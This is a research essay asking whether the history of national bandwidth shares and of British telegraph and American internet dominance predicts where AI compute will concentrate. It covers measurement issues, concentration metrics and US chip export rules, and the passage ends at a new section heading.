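# Does the History of Telecommunication Bandwidth Predict Where AI Compute Will Concentrate?

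## Bandwidth, AI compute and the question that links them

Telecommunication bandwidth is the rate at which a network can carry information. AI compute is the processing capacity of chips suited to training and running large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both are spread very unequally across countries, and a different country leads in each. Hilbert (2016), in *The bad news is that the digital access divide is here to stay*, estimated the bandwidth installed in 172 countries and found that China overtook the United States, the previous leader, in 2011 and had roughly twice as much by 2014. The United States is far ahead in AI compute. The research group Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

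Forecasters have practical reasons to use the history of bandwidth as a guide to AI compute. Epoch AI's counts of AI chips begin in 2022, whereas Hilbert's bandwidth series begins in 1986 and covers several generations of equipment, from the fixed telephone line to mobile broadband. Both kinds of capacity are expensive and go out of date quickly. Hilbert found that national shares of bandwidth follow national income more than population, and a forecaster could reasonably expect the same of data centers that cost billions of dollars. He also describes a repeating cycle in which some countries adopt a new technology early and pull ahead, others catch up, and then the next technology starts the process again. If AI compute follows this pattern, the American lead might just be the early part of such a cycle.

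The history of bandwidth can support two different forecasts. The ten largest countries together kept 70 to 75% of the world total, but several of the large holders changed and the lead passed from the United States to China. One reader could cite this history to argue that AI compute will stay in a few countries, and another could cite it to argue that the United States will lose its lead. They could both be right, because the two forecasts are about different things. It is therefore better to ask separately whether a few countries will go on holding most of the world's AI compute, whether they will be the same countries as today, and whether the leader will stay the leader.

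### What bandwidth measures

Hilbert calculates a country's installed bandwidth potential from its telecom subscriptions, such as phone lines, home broadband connections and mobile plans. He multiplies the number of subscriptions of each type by the speed of that type in bits per second, then adds up the results. A digital fixed telephone line, for instance, carries 64 kilobits (64,000 bits) per second.

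A country with one million digital phone lines and nothing else has an installed bandwidth potential of 64 billion bits per second. If 100,000 households also get broadband at 10 million bits per second, those connections add a trillion bits per second, about sixteen times the capacity of all the phone lines, even though only one household in ten has broadband. A country that adopts a faster technology early can therefore climb the ranking quickly, even if its number of subscriptions barely changes.

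Hilbert's figure is for "potential" bandwidth, meaning what users could receive, and actual traffic is far smaller. In earlier work, he and a co-author estimated that the average user fills the available bandwidth for only about nine minutes a day, and he notes that the network would collapse if everybody tried to use their full speed at once. Installed bandwidth also differs from international bandwidth, which is the capacity of links that cross national borders, such as submarine cables. A country whose residents mostly watch and read things stored on domestic servers could have a lot of installed bandwidth and fairly little international bandwidth.

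### What AI compute is

A modern AI model is a neural network, in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. To train one, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text, images or other data, and chips carry out the arithmetic that adjusts the weights until the model performs its tasks well. The chips that do this efficiently are specialized, and many descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to draw images on a screen. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains that developers link thousands of these chips into a cluster that works as a single system, typically in one large data center because communication between distant chips wastes time.

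xAI's Colossus was the leading AI cluster in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). It had 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since become the largest. Bandwidth is much less physically concentrated, because Hilbert's totals come from millions of separate connections in homes and on mobile phones.

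Training produces a model's weights, and Sastry and colleagues call it the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. The developer can then run many copies of the model at once to answer users' requests, which is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service has to produce an enormous number of them. Because the weights are data, a company can train a model in one country and run it in another without physically transporting anything, as it would have to do with chips.

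Chip counts do not usually separate the two jobs, since much of the hardware can do either. A country's total also does not show how much compute its most advanced developers have. Epoch AI argues that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models.

### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ a good deal in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents rather than just counting them. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of operations per second that a chip can perform on 8-bit numbers, divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. AI labs now widely use 8-bit numbers, a compact format, for both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations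 per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. If each of the 200,000 chips in Colossus equaled one H100, the site would hold a little over 1% of that total, so a few construction projects can greatly change a small country's share.

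The unit relies on manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can fall short of them. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, which may be some time before they are switched on, and does not subtract retired chips. Leaving out retirements has a limited effect because, at 3.3-fold growth a year, chips from the last two years make up about nine tenths of the stock. A more serious problem is that chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. An error of that size would not change the order of countries as far apart as the United States and China, but it could easily reorder countries with similar shares.

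### Hosting, ownership and use

Even a perfect count of chips would not settle which country each chip belongs to. Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, is an example. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) attributes Johor's rise as the world's second largest AI hub to the relationship between Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese developer behind TikTok. Suppose Oracle owns a thousand chips in a Johor data center and rents them to ByteDance. The chips count for Malaysia by hosting (where the chips are), for the United States by ownership (where the owner has its headquarters), and for China by use (where the developer running work on them has its headquarters).

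The amounts of compute involved can be large. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a five-year agreement that would give Tencent, another Chinese company, access to roughly 100,000 AI chips in Oracle data centers across Southeast Asia. Neither company has confirmed it. The reports don't identify the chips, so the 100,000 can't yet be converted into H100-equivalents.

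The three counts are easy to confuse because some of the published figures are similar. Epoch AI's 72% for the United States is a hosting figure and comes largely from customs records. Epoch AI also estimates that five American hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centers around the world, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This ownership figure includes chips the five companies keep abroad and excludes chips in the United States that belong to anyone else. The part abroad is probably substantial, since American companies operate 48%, by investment value, of the 775 data center projects outside the United States covered in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*.

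Use is harder to observe. Epoch AI warns in *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, and it estimates use separately in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those estimates cover only the leading developers, and a national figure would require assigning each one to its home country. Smuggling complicates the count for China in particular. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. China's hosting total should include those chips but not the ones that ByteDance rents in Johor, Malaysia, regardless of how much Chinese work they do.

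American law now draws on all three ideas. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, which is a test of use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires a license for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States from that requirement. The country requirement is a test of hosting, and the exemption comes close to a test of ownership. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

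The rule may bring the three counts closer together. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes an industry source who thinks up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia may never materialize. *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (Reuters, 2026) covers the Chinese developers' response. If ByteDance moved a job from Johor to an equal amount of compute in China, China's share by hosting would rise, but its share by use would not change.

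This problem is much smaller for bandwidth. Hilbert measures capacity at the user's end, so the equipment and the people it serves are almost always in the same place. A family in Shanghai cannot rent a broadband line in Texas to watch films at home. Compute can be hosted in one country and used in another, so no single compute figure corresponds to his. Hosting is like installed bandwidth because it refers to equipment on a country's soil, while use is like it because it refers to the people the equipment serves.

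### Measuring concentration

The top-three share is the percentage held by the three largest countries. If the world had four countries with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of its AI compute, the top-three share would be 90%. The top-ten share is the same measure for the ten largest. It is informative for Hilbert's 172 countries because any ten would hold only about 6% if all 172 had equal shares.

The effective number of countries takes account of how unequal the large holders are among themselves. The recipe is to square each country's share, add the squares, and divide one by the sum:

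effective number = 1 / (0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10²) = 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3

The world is then as concentrated as one with 3.3 countries of equal size. Four equal countries would give 4, and a single country holding everything would give 1. The table shows how different changes in the shares affect both measures.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | Top-three share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
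| Starting point | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 90% | 3.3 |
| A and B trade places | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 90% | 3.3 |
| C and D trade places | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 90% | 3.3 |
| A pulls far ahead | 65% | 13% | 12% | 10% | 90% | 2.2 |

Neither measure changes when A and B trade places, even though the world has a new leader, or when D pushes C out of the top three. A stable top-three or top-ten share is therefore evidence about whether a few countries hold most of the total, but not about which countries they are. In the last row, the top-three share is still 90%, but A now holds five times as much as B, and only the effective number reflects this change.

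The result can also depend on whether shares are measured by hosting, ownership or use. If companies from A owned all of D's chips at the starting point and rented them to developers from B, the shares by hosting would not change. By ownership, A would have 50%, B 30%, C 20% and D nothing, and the effective number would fall to 2.6. By use, A and B would have 40% each, so A would no longer lead.

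### What compute governance assumes

Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips and data centers it needs. Sastry and colleagues favor controlling chips partly because governments can detect, count and withhold physical goods, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute told TIME in 2024 that if the infrastructure is on your territory, "then you can enforce compliance." A government may also have power over chips abroad, through the company that owns them or through a chokepoint in the supply chain, a stage that few actors control and others cannot readily bypass. Compute governance works best if a few governments together have power over most of the world's AI compute. If fifty countries each had a meaningful share and set their own rules, a developer who disliked one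 country's rules could move its work to another. It would be less damaging if a different country took the lead in compute, provided that country was willing to enforce similar rules.

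## The record of installed bandwidth, 1986 to 2017

Hilbert built his series to test the popular claim that the digital divide, the gap between rich and poor countries in access to digital communication, was closing. Researchers usually measured the divide by counting subscriptions, and by that measure it was shrinking quickly. In 2014 the world had 6.8 billion mobile subscriptions for 7.0 billion people. Few people want more than two or three subscriptions each, so once people in rich countries had enough, the gap was bound to narrow as poor countries added more.

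Hilbert thought counting subscriptions had become misleading. In the late 1980s nearly every subscription was a fixed telephone line with the same capacity, so a country's share of the world's lines was also its share of the world's bandwidth. By 2013 one subscription might be a basic mobile phone and another a fiber-optic connection many times faster.

The countries in his study have 96% of the world's population and 99% of its income, and his figures cover every year from 1986 to 2014.

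### How Hilbert calculated the totals

Most of Hilbert's subscription counts come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which collects them from national authorities. The counts cover analog and digital phone lines, dial-up connections, DSL (broadband over telephone wires), cable, fiber, satellite and four generations of mobile phone. He also includes tablets and wearable devices, but he had only regional totals for these, so he divided the totals among countries according to how many mobile phones each had.

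The speeds are harder to establish. Until about 2007 he mostly gave each technology a standard speed, such as 128 kilobits per second for ISDN, an early digital internet connection. This stopped working once broadband spread, because two DSL lines could have very different speeds. From 2007 he used speed tests that people run on their own connections, which the company Ookla collects through sites such as Speedtest.net. He reports an average of about 180,000 tests per country per day in 2010. For each country he added the average upload speed to the average download speed.

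The tests give a single average for all fixed broadband in a country, without separating fiber, cable and DSL. Hilbert's *Methodological and Statistical Background on a 2014 UPDATE* estimates fiber speeds from what providers offered, assumes that cable downloads run three times as fast as DSL, and solves for the DSL speed that would produce the measured average. If these assumptions are wrong, the figures for each technology are wrong too, but the national totals stay the same.

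The last step adjusts for compression, which stores the same content in fewer bits. A connection of a given speed can deliver far more pictures today than in 1986 because each picture takes up fewer bits. Hilbert therefore converts every total into "optimally compressed" bits, the number that the same content would need with the best methods available in 2014. He compares this to adjusting prices for inflation. To make the conversion, he estimated how much of each region's traffic was text, images, sound and video, and how well the software in common use compressed each.

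His method note illustrates the adjustment with a tiny imaginary network. In 1986 it has one subscription of 2 bits per second. Half the capacity carries uncompressed images and the other half carries text compressed by a factor of 2. By 2014 there are two subscriptions of 6 bits per second each. Two thirds of the capacity carries images compressed by a factor of 13, and one third carries text compressed by a factor of 5. The best possible factors are 16 for images and 7 for text. Each entry in the image and text rows is the capacity in use, multiplied by that year's compression factor and divided by the best possible factor.

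| | 1986 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions × speed | 1 × 2 = 2 bits per second | 2 × 6 = 12 bits per second |
| Images | 1 × 1 ÷ 16 = 0.06 | 8 × 13 ÷ 16 = 6.50 |
| Text | 1 × 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29 | 4 × 5 ÷ 7 = 2.86 |
| Optimally compressed total | 0.35 bits per second | 9.36 bits per second |

The raw capacity grew sixfold, but the capacity to deliver content grew about 27-fold. The effect is also large in the real data, where a digital phone line with a raw speed of 64 kilobits per second counts as only about 12. Hilbert estimated in earlier work that better compression added over 10% a year to the growth of the world's telecommunicated information between 1986 and 2007, more than either new infrastructure or better hardware.

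Compression matters much less for comparing countries in the same year. Hilbert's estimates for 2014 imply that the adjustment lowers fixed broadband download speeds to about 93% of their raw value in North America, 94% in the Asia-Pacific region and 80% in Africa. The reduction is larger in Africa because less of its traffic was video, which software at the time already compressed about as well as possible. The gap between the United States and China in 2014 would therefore be almost the same without the adjustment.

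### National shares up to 2014

In 1986 the United States, Japan, France and Germany held more than half of the world's installed bandwidth. China joined the leading countries in the 1990s and had 7% of the total in 1996. In the second half of the 2000s Japan, South Korea and China ranked second, third and fourth. By 2010 the American share had fallen below 15%, a little over half of what it had been in the late 1980s, and that was the last year in which the United States ranked first. In 2011 China had 1.30 petabits per second and the United States 1.26. (A petabit is a million billion bits.)

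Hilbert is inconsistent about how far ahead of the United States China was by 2014. He writes "more than twice" in the abstract and "almost twice" in the body, and gives China's share as 29% in one place and 28% in another. Both figures are slightly more than twice the American share of 13%, so the abstract's wording fits his numbers better.

The ten largest countries together held about 70% of installed bandwidth for most of the period and almost 75% in 2014. The three largest usually held 40 to 45% but reached 50% in 2014.

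The summary's figures for the top ten and top three countries both describe 2014, so they do not show that the world's bandwidth narrowed from ten countries to three. In that year China and the United States together held 42%, the third country held about 8%, and the other seven countries in the top ten shared about 25%. The actual increase in concentration was a rise of five to ten percentage points in the top-three share.

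Countries with less bandwidth did not gain from the changes among the largest holders. Press points out in *The Digital Divide Has Persisted over the Life of the Internet* that the 162 countries outside the top ten had a slightly larger share of installed bandwidth in 2001 than before, but by 2014 their share was smaller than in 1986.

### The later data and China's lead

*Digital Data Divide Database* (Hilbert, 2019) extended the series to 2017 for 168 countries. *人类发展报告2019* (2019), the Chinese edition of the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Report, gives the national shares for three of the years covered. The table lists the five largest holders in each of those years, with concentration measures calculated from the shares of the top ten.

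| | 1987 | 2007 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | United States, 28% | Japan, 19% | China, 37% |
| Second | Japan, 11% | United States, 17% | United States, 12% |
| Third | France, 7% | South Korea, 10% | Japan, 5% |
| Fourth | Germany, 6% | Germany, 9% | South Korea, 4% |
| Fifth | United Kingdom, 5% | China, 8% | Russia, 3% |
| Top-three share | 46% | 46% | 54% |
| Top-ten share | 72% | 79% | 71% |
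| Effective number of countries | about 9 | about 10 | about 6 |

China's lead grew after 2014. In 2017, China had about three times as much installed bandwidth as the United States, and more than the other nine countries in the top ten combined.

The top-ten share was almost the same in 2017 as in 1987, but more of it belonged to the leading country. The nine countries behind the leader held 44% of the world total in 1987 and 34% in 2017, and China's very large share made up for the decline. This is why the effective number of countries fell from about nine to about six. Judging by the national figures, the top-ten share probably stayed near 70% because gains and losses happened to cancel out, rather than because something kept it there.

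The top ten countries changed too. Between 1987 and 2017, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia replaced the United Kingdom, Italy, Canada and Spain. The United States, Japan, France, Germany, Russia and South Korea were in the top ten in both years. Someone who predicted in 1987 that the top ten would be the same thirty years later would have been right about six countries and missed the future leader.

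The later data differ from the 2016 study in two ways that matter for forecasting. The top-ten share in 2007 was 79%, so the range over the three decades was wider than the 70 to 75% in the 2016 study. Japan ranked first that year, whereas the United States stays in first place until 2010 in the 2016 study. If the later figures are right, the United States lost the lead to Japan before China took it, and Japan held it only briefly. In UNDP's data, South Korea rose from tenth place to third between 1987 and 2007, and China rose from outside the top ten to fifth, although UNDP describes the ranking as having changed little over that period.

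Hilbert's database ends in 2017, so it cannot show whether China still leads. For the United States to have drawn level by 2026, its installed bandwidth would have had to grow about 13% faster than China's every year for nine years, and China was still pulling ahead when the data ended. China therefore probably still leads, but confirming this would require repeating the calculation with both countries' subscriptions and speeds since 2017.

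### Income, population and policy

Hilbert supports the link between bandwidth and income by comparing bandwidth with subscriptions. Subscriptions are distributed much like population, with upper-middle-income countries having 34% of the world's population and 37% of its subscriptions. Bandwidth is distributed more like income. In 2014, lower-middle-income countries had 7% of the world's income and 7% of its bandwidth. Hilbert lists India second in the world by number of subscriptions, but it held only 2% of installed bandwidth in 2017.

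The same pattern appears when Hilbert compares individual countries. He plotted bandwidth per person against income per person for 100 countries in 2013, and the points lie roughly along a diagonal line. Subscriptions level off at about two per person in rich and poor countries alike, but bandwidth keeps rising with income. He concludes that the bandwidth gap could last as long as the income gap. He also notes that the correlation does not prove that income is the cause.

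South Korea, Hong Kong, Japan, Lithuania, Russia and China had much more bandwidth than expected for their incomes, while the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Switzerland, Norway and Australia had much less.

These exceptions matter because they include the two largest holders, China and the United States. China had more bandwidth than its national income would predict, and the United States had less. The United States had the larger national income at market exchange rates throughout the period, so if bandwidth had followed income exactly, it would still have ranked first in 2014 and 2017, ahead of China. Income is still a good guide to why most countries hold very little bandwidth.

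The regional figures to 2017 also weaken the case for a link between bandwidth and income. UNDP finds that the distribution of bandwidth among world regions matches neither population nor national income. East Asia and the Pacific had 52% of the total.

Government policy may account for part of the difference. Hilbert notes that South Korea, Japan and Lithuania were well known for government-led broadband programs, and he asks how much such programs can achieve but does not try to measure it. Press argues that policy may matter even more among the ten largest holders than elsewhere. His example is his son in South Korea, who in 2016 paid $22 a month for 100 megabits per second in each direction and could choose between several providers. Press himself paid considerably more for much slower service in the United States, where only one provider was available to him. One family's experience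 is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Hilbert's finding that South Korea is above the income line and the United States below it.

### How new technology widens the gap

National incomes change too slowly to explain why the bandwidth gap between rich and poor countries kept growing and shrinking. Hilbert attributes these swings to a cycle in which early adopters of a new technology pull ahead and other countries then catch up.

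Broadband is his clearest example. In 2000 a person in a high-income country had on average 10 times as much bandwidth as a person elsewhere. The ratio rose to 18 by 2007, while broadband was new, then fell to 6 by 2014 as broadband spread. In the later database the ratio fell further, from 22.4 in 2007 to 3.4 in 2017. Because everyone's connections were getting faster, the absolute gap grew the whole time, from about 45 kilobits per second in 2000 to about 45 megabits per second in 2017.

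Japan and South Korea together held 16% of the world's bandwidth in 2001. They adopted fiber early, and their combined share rose to 28% in 2006, then fell back to 16% by 2014. Over the same years, the share held by China and Russia fell from 15% to 11% and then rose to 33%.

China's rise fits only part of this account. It overtook the United States while broadband was spreading, several years after the early adopters had made their gains. It did so partly because it had so many people left to connect. The cycle might explain why Japan and South Korea could not keep their large shares, but China, which gained most from the catch-up phase, became the new leader and then kept gaining. Hilbert's mechanism could have been used to predict that others would catch up with the leaders of 2007, but not that one country would hold 37% ten years later.

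Hilbert also tracks inequality among countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has the same amount and close to 1 when a single country has everything. The coefficient for national bandwidth was lowest in 1994, at 0.866, and highest in 2006, at 0.899. It rose again between 2011 and 2014 but had no lasting trend over the three decades, while the coefficient for subscriptions fell steadily.

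The Gini coefficient is high and varies little, largely because it gives every country equal weight, and most of the 172 countries are small and have very little bandwidth whichever country leads. It peaked in 2006, but in 2007 the effective number of countries was about ten, higher than in 1987 or 2017. Countries outside the top group had little bandwidth then, while Japan, the United States, South Korea, Germany and China all had substantial shares. The effective number is therefore more useful for forecasting whether one country will dominate, because the Gini coefficient mostly reflects how little bandwidth the small countries have.

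Concentration among countries can also increase while individuals become more equal. Hilbert estimated the distribution among people by assuming that whoever has the best internet connection also has the best mobile phone, and so on down the scale. The assumption is crude, but he thinks its biases roughly cancel out. By this estimate, inequality among individuals fell noticeably between 2009 and 2014, partly because China's growing share was spread across a large population.

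### How reliable the series is

The speed tests are a weak point in the data because people choose whether to run them, so the sample is not random. People may be more likely to run a test when they have just paid for a fast connection or want to know why theirs is slow. Hilbert acknowledges that testing habits, the mix of technologies tested and the structure of national markets could affect the results. He used the tests because they cover most of the world and because operators often advertise higher speeds than they deliver. He filled gaps with averages from the same region or from similar countries, and corrected results he suspected were biased.

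How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. In 2011 China was only 3% ahead of the United States, which is well within the expected error for such data, so the crossover could easily have happened a year earlier or later. For China's lead in 2017 to be false, the tests would have had to overstate Chinese speeds about threefold relative to American ones, and biases in who runs a speed test are unlikely to be that large. Japan's two-point lead over the United States in 2007 is much less certain, especially since the 2016 study puts the United States ahead.

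The change of method in 2007 is another possible source of error. The estimates switched from standard speeds for each technology to measured speeds at about the time the ranking began to change quickly. A country whose broadband was faster than the standard speed would have gained share simply because the measurement improved. This could distort comparisons between the years just before and just after 2007. It cannot explain the rise of Japan and South Korea, which came before the switch, or China's growth after 2011, when Hilbert was using speed tests throughout.

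National shares of installed bandwidth would match shares of actual traffic if people everywhere used the same fraction of their capacity. Hilbert grants that they don't quite do so, since prices and habits differ between countries. A country that installs fast fiber in homes where people mostly send messages would rank higher by capacity than by traffic. His totals therefore show where the access equipment is, but are weaker evidence of where people communicate most. They also omit the capacity of links between countries, where a different country could lead.

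The hardest limitation to overcome is that there is only one history. The series' 32 annual values are not independent tests of whether a leader keeps its position, because most of the equipment installed in one year is still there the next. The 2016 study contains one change of leader, and the later database contains at least two, but the extra one depends on the doubtful result for 2007. One or two changes are too few to estimate how often a leading country loses its place. The undisputed change also took place under unusual conditions, when the world's most populous country was getting richer very fast and still had hundreds of millions of people to connect.

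## Older networks and the loss of a central position

Hilbert's series contains only one undisputed change of leader, so we can also look at other networks that a single country once dominated. British companies owned most of the world's submarine telegraph cables in the late nineteenth century, and most traffic on the early internet passed through the United States. Both networks carried messages across borders, so the country at the center could sometimes read or block other countries' messages. It kept some of that power even as its share fell.

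### Britain and the submarine telegraph

Submarine telegraph cables, which carried messages as electrical pulses along copper wire on the seabed, began regular service between Britain and North America in 1866. In 1892 British companies owned about two thirds of the world's cable by length. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy* gives a total of over 298,000 nautical miles for 1921, of which British companies owned 44%, still far more than the 24% owned by American companies. By 1923 the British share was just under 43%, about a third lower than in 1892.

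Britain's starting share is uncertain. Ahvenainen, a historian of the telegraph, estimates that about 80% of all submarine cables were British or British-owned until the First World War. If he is right, the fall was larger and most of it happened in only about a decade. Some of that fall would come from a change of definition, though, because the 1921 figure counts only company cables, not those the British government owned.

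Britain had several advantages at the start. Its industry was more advanced, and one British firm made two thirds of the cables laid in the nineteenth century. London investors could finance cable projects even though they often failed. British shipowners were eager customers because they could telegraph a captain in port and send him wherever prices were best. The colonies provided more customers and landing sites, including Ireland and Newfoundland at either end of the shortest Atlantic crossing. In 1896 British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships, so even a foreign rival might need British help to lay or repair a line.

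National shares can be a misleading measure of who controlled the network. *Communication and empire* (Winseck and Pike, 2008) shows that cable companies of different nationalities formed cartels, which fixed prices and often divided routes and revenue. The largest British group, the Eastern Telegraph Company, had affiliates in Africa that received subsidies from France, Germany, Spain and Portugal as well as Britain. French and German companies that opened their own routes to South America gained access to the market only by allying with Eastern's affiliates, so British influence there was greater than a count of cables would suggest.

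British companies lost control of the busiest route, the North Atlantic, through a takeover that left the cables where they were. The American company Western Union ran the telegraph network on land in North America, and a transatlantic cable was of little use without access to it. Western Union used this leverage to set its own terms when it joined the British-led cartel in 1882. In 1912 it gained control of the main British company on the route. The British government approved the takeover in return for some say over prices.

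Competitors also built new routes. Britton and Ahvenainen (2011), in *Showdown in South America*, describe how James Scrymser, a New York entrepreneur, exploited a gap in the British system along South America's west coast. He worked within the cartel for about a decade and broke away in 1892. According to Winseck and Pike, he then laid a cable from Peru to Chile and bought a telegraph company that gave him a connection to Buenos Aires, which helped lower prices.

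### Cable power in wartime

Britain used its position against Germany as soon as the First World War began. Within four hours of the declaration of war, a British ship had cut both cables between Germany and the United States, which had carried 826,000 messages the year before. Britain rerouted one of them to Canada, and France took the other. In all, the Allies captured about 20,000 nautical miles of German cable.

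Germany could not do the same to Britain, because the British network had too many alternative routes. A 1911 assessment found that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, according to the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford. Germany did cut Allied cables at two remote islands, but neither interruption was very serious or lengthy, according to Encyclopedia Britannica.

After Britain used its position in the cable network to cut Germany off, Germany had to fall back on radio, which British intelligence could intercept. In the longer term, radio was less favorable to Britain, because a radio signal needs no cable or landing site along its route. Eastern remained dominant outside the North Atlantic until the 1920s, when shortwave radio became a serious competitor. Shortwave and the Depression together nearly bankrupted the cable companies in the 1930s.

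The war also gave other countries a reason to reduce their dependence on British cables. In 1920 the United States refused to let Western Union land a cable in Florida because the cable would have connected to a British network that might claim a monopoly on communication with Brazil. In April 1921 the Senate passed a bill that let the president grant, withhold or revoke permission to land cables on American territory. The United States owned much less cable than Britain, but it could still decide which cables reached its shores.

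### The American share of the internet

The figures for the internet measure capacity instead of length. *The Decline of a U.S.-Centric Global Network* (Mauldin, 2023) uses data from the research firm TeleGeography to calculate the share of international capacity that has one end in the United States. In 2003 the share was 98% for links between world regions and 42% for all links between countries. By 2022 these shares had fallen to about 82% and 27%.

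The two series allow an estimate of why the American share fell. If nearly all American links cross between regions, then links between regions made up about 43% of the world's international capacity in 2003 (42 ÷ 98) and 33% in 2022 (27 ÷ 82). Had the United States kept its 98% of interregional capacity, its share of the total would still have fallen to about 32%. The growth of links within regions therefore accounts for roughly ten of the fifteen percentage points the United States lost. The other five came from new links between other regions. The estimate is rough because it ignores links between the United States and Canada.

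Most of the decline may have come before 2009. Stronge (2019), in *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?*, found that each region's dependence on the United States had been mostly flat since then, although Asia and Oceania had become a little less dependent. He put the American share of international internet capacity at 23% in 2019, which is lower than Mauldin's figure for 2022. The share has clearly fallen since 2003, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain, because either the share recovered slightly after 2019 or the two figures cover somewhat different capacity.

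Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota estimated in 2008 that the American share of the world's internet traffic had fallen from 70% to about 25% in a decade. Traffic also grows when people in other countries start going online and messaging each other, so the American share could fall quickly even while American traffic kept growing.

More recent figures for Europe show the same trend. According to slides presented by TeleGeography (2025), the share of Europe's international internet bandwidth that connects to the United States and Canada has dropped. Europe has itself become a hub for its neighbors. About 80% of Africa's international connectivity goes to Europe, as does almost 100% of North Africa's. Europe has therefore taken over some of the central role, although its links are spread over many countries.

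### Why traffic stopped passing through the United States

The early internet had few direct connections between networks outside the United States. Two internet providers in the same Asian city might each have a link to an American carrier but none to each other, so an email between their customers would cross the Pacific twice. The Benton Institute's *Internet Traffic Begins to Bypass the US* notes that data sent between two places in the same country often passed through the United States. This made sense at the time because the highest-capacity cables led there and connections there were among the cheapest.

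Internet exchanges, where many networks connect their equipment and hand over traffic directly, removed the need for the detour. Once both providers join a local exchange, the email stays in the city and neither has to pay for capacity across the Pacific. Each new member also makes the exchange more useful to the others. Regional exchanges keep traffic between neighboring countries within the region, which is one reason capacity within regions could grow so much.

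Caching also reduces long-distance traffic, by keeping copies of videos on servers close to the people who watch them. Suppose 100,000 people in Brazil watch a one-gigabyte video stored in the United States. International cables would have to carry 100,000 gigabytes, but a cache in Brazil reduces that to one gigabyte because local networks can deliver the copy to each viewer. Since American companies supplied so much of the world's popular content, caching removed a lot of traffic from links to the United States.

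These two changes affect American power differently. An email exchanged directly between two foreign providers may involve no American company, but when a viewer in Brazil watches a video from Google's local cache, Google still owns the server and knows what the viewer watched.

### Watching traffic and cutting it off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman set out a theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to develop hubs because a new member gains most by connecting where many others already are, which makes the hub more attractive to the next one. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, but a government with authority over a hub can also use it to watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect after a prison design that lets one guard observe every inmate. It can also deny others access, which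 they call the chokepoint effect.

They set two conditions. The government must have physical or legal authority over the hub, and it must have laws and agencies that let it use that authority. If hubs are spread over several countries, those countries may have to act together.

Their example of both effects is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, and after the September 11 attacks in 2001 the US Treasury subpoenaed data from it. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman think neither the EU nor the US could easily have done this alone. But by their own account, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again in 2018 after American threats, even though the EU opposed it.

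On the internet, the United States could watch traffic but could not cut other states off. A program called PRISM let it compel American technology companies to hand over data on foreigners. Separately, AT&T and other telecommunications companies helped the National Security Agency (NSA) copy data that passed through their networks. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called this "a home game for us."

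Excluding another country would have required different powers. The American government had few legal ways to order internet companies to drop foreign users, since it had largely committed itself to leaving online business alone. Successive administrations also thought an open internet was good for American companies and would help spread democracy. They even made exceptions to sanctions so that technology companies could support open communication in Iran.

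This explanation mixes things the United States could not do with things it chose not to do. The difference matters for a forecast because a government can acquire a missing legal power much faster than it can build a new network. SWIFT refused an international request for its data in 1992 but gave way after 2001, when the Treasury decided that it could issue enforceable subpoenas. The fact that a country has never cut others off is therefore weak evidence that it will be unable to do so later.

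Farrell and Newman may also overstate how much of the internet passes through American territory. They cite an estimate that 70% of global web traffic goes through Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia. Stronge tested the popular version of this claim and found that the Washington area had about 9% of the country's international internet capacity and 9% of its data centers. The United States as a whole had only 30 to 40% of the world's data centers. The evidence for American surveillance comes largely from leaked documents about particular programs, so it does not depend on the 70% figure.

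### What remained as the share fell

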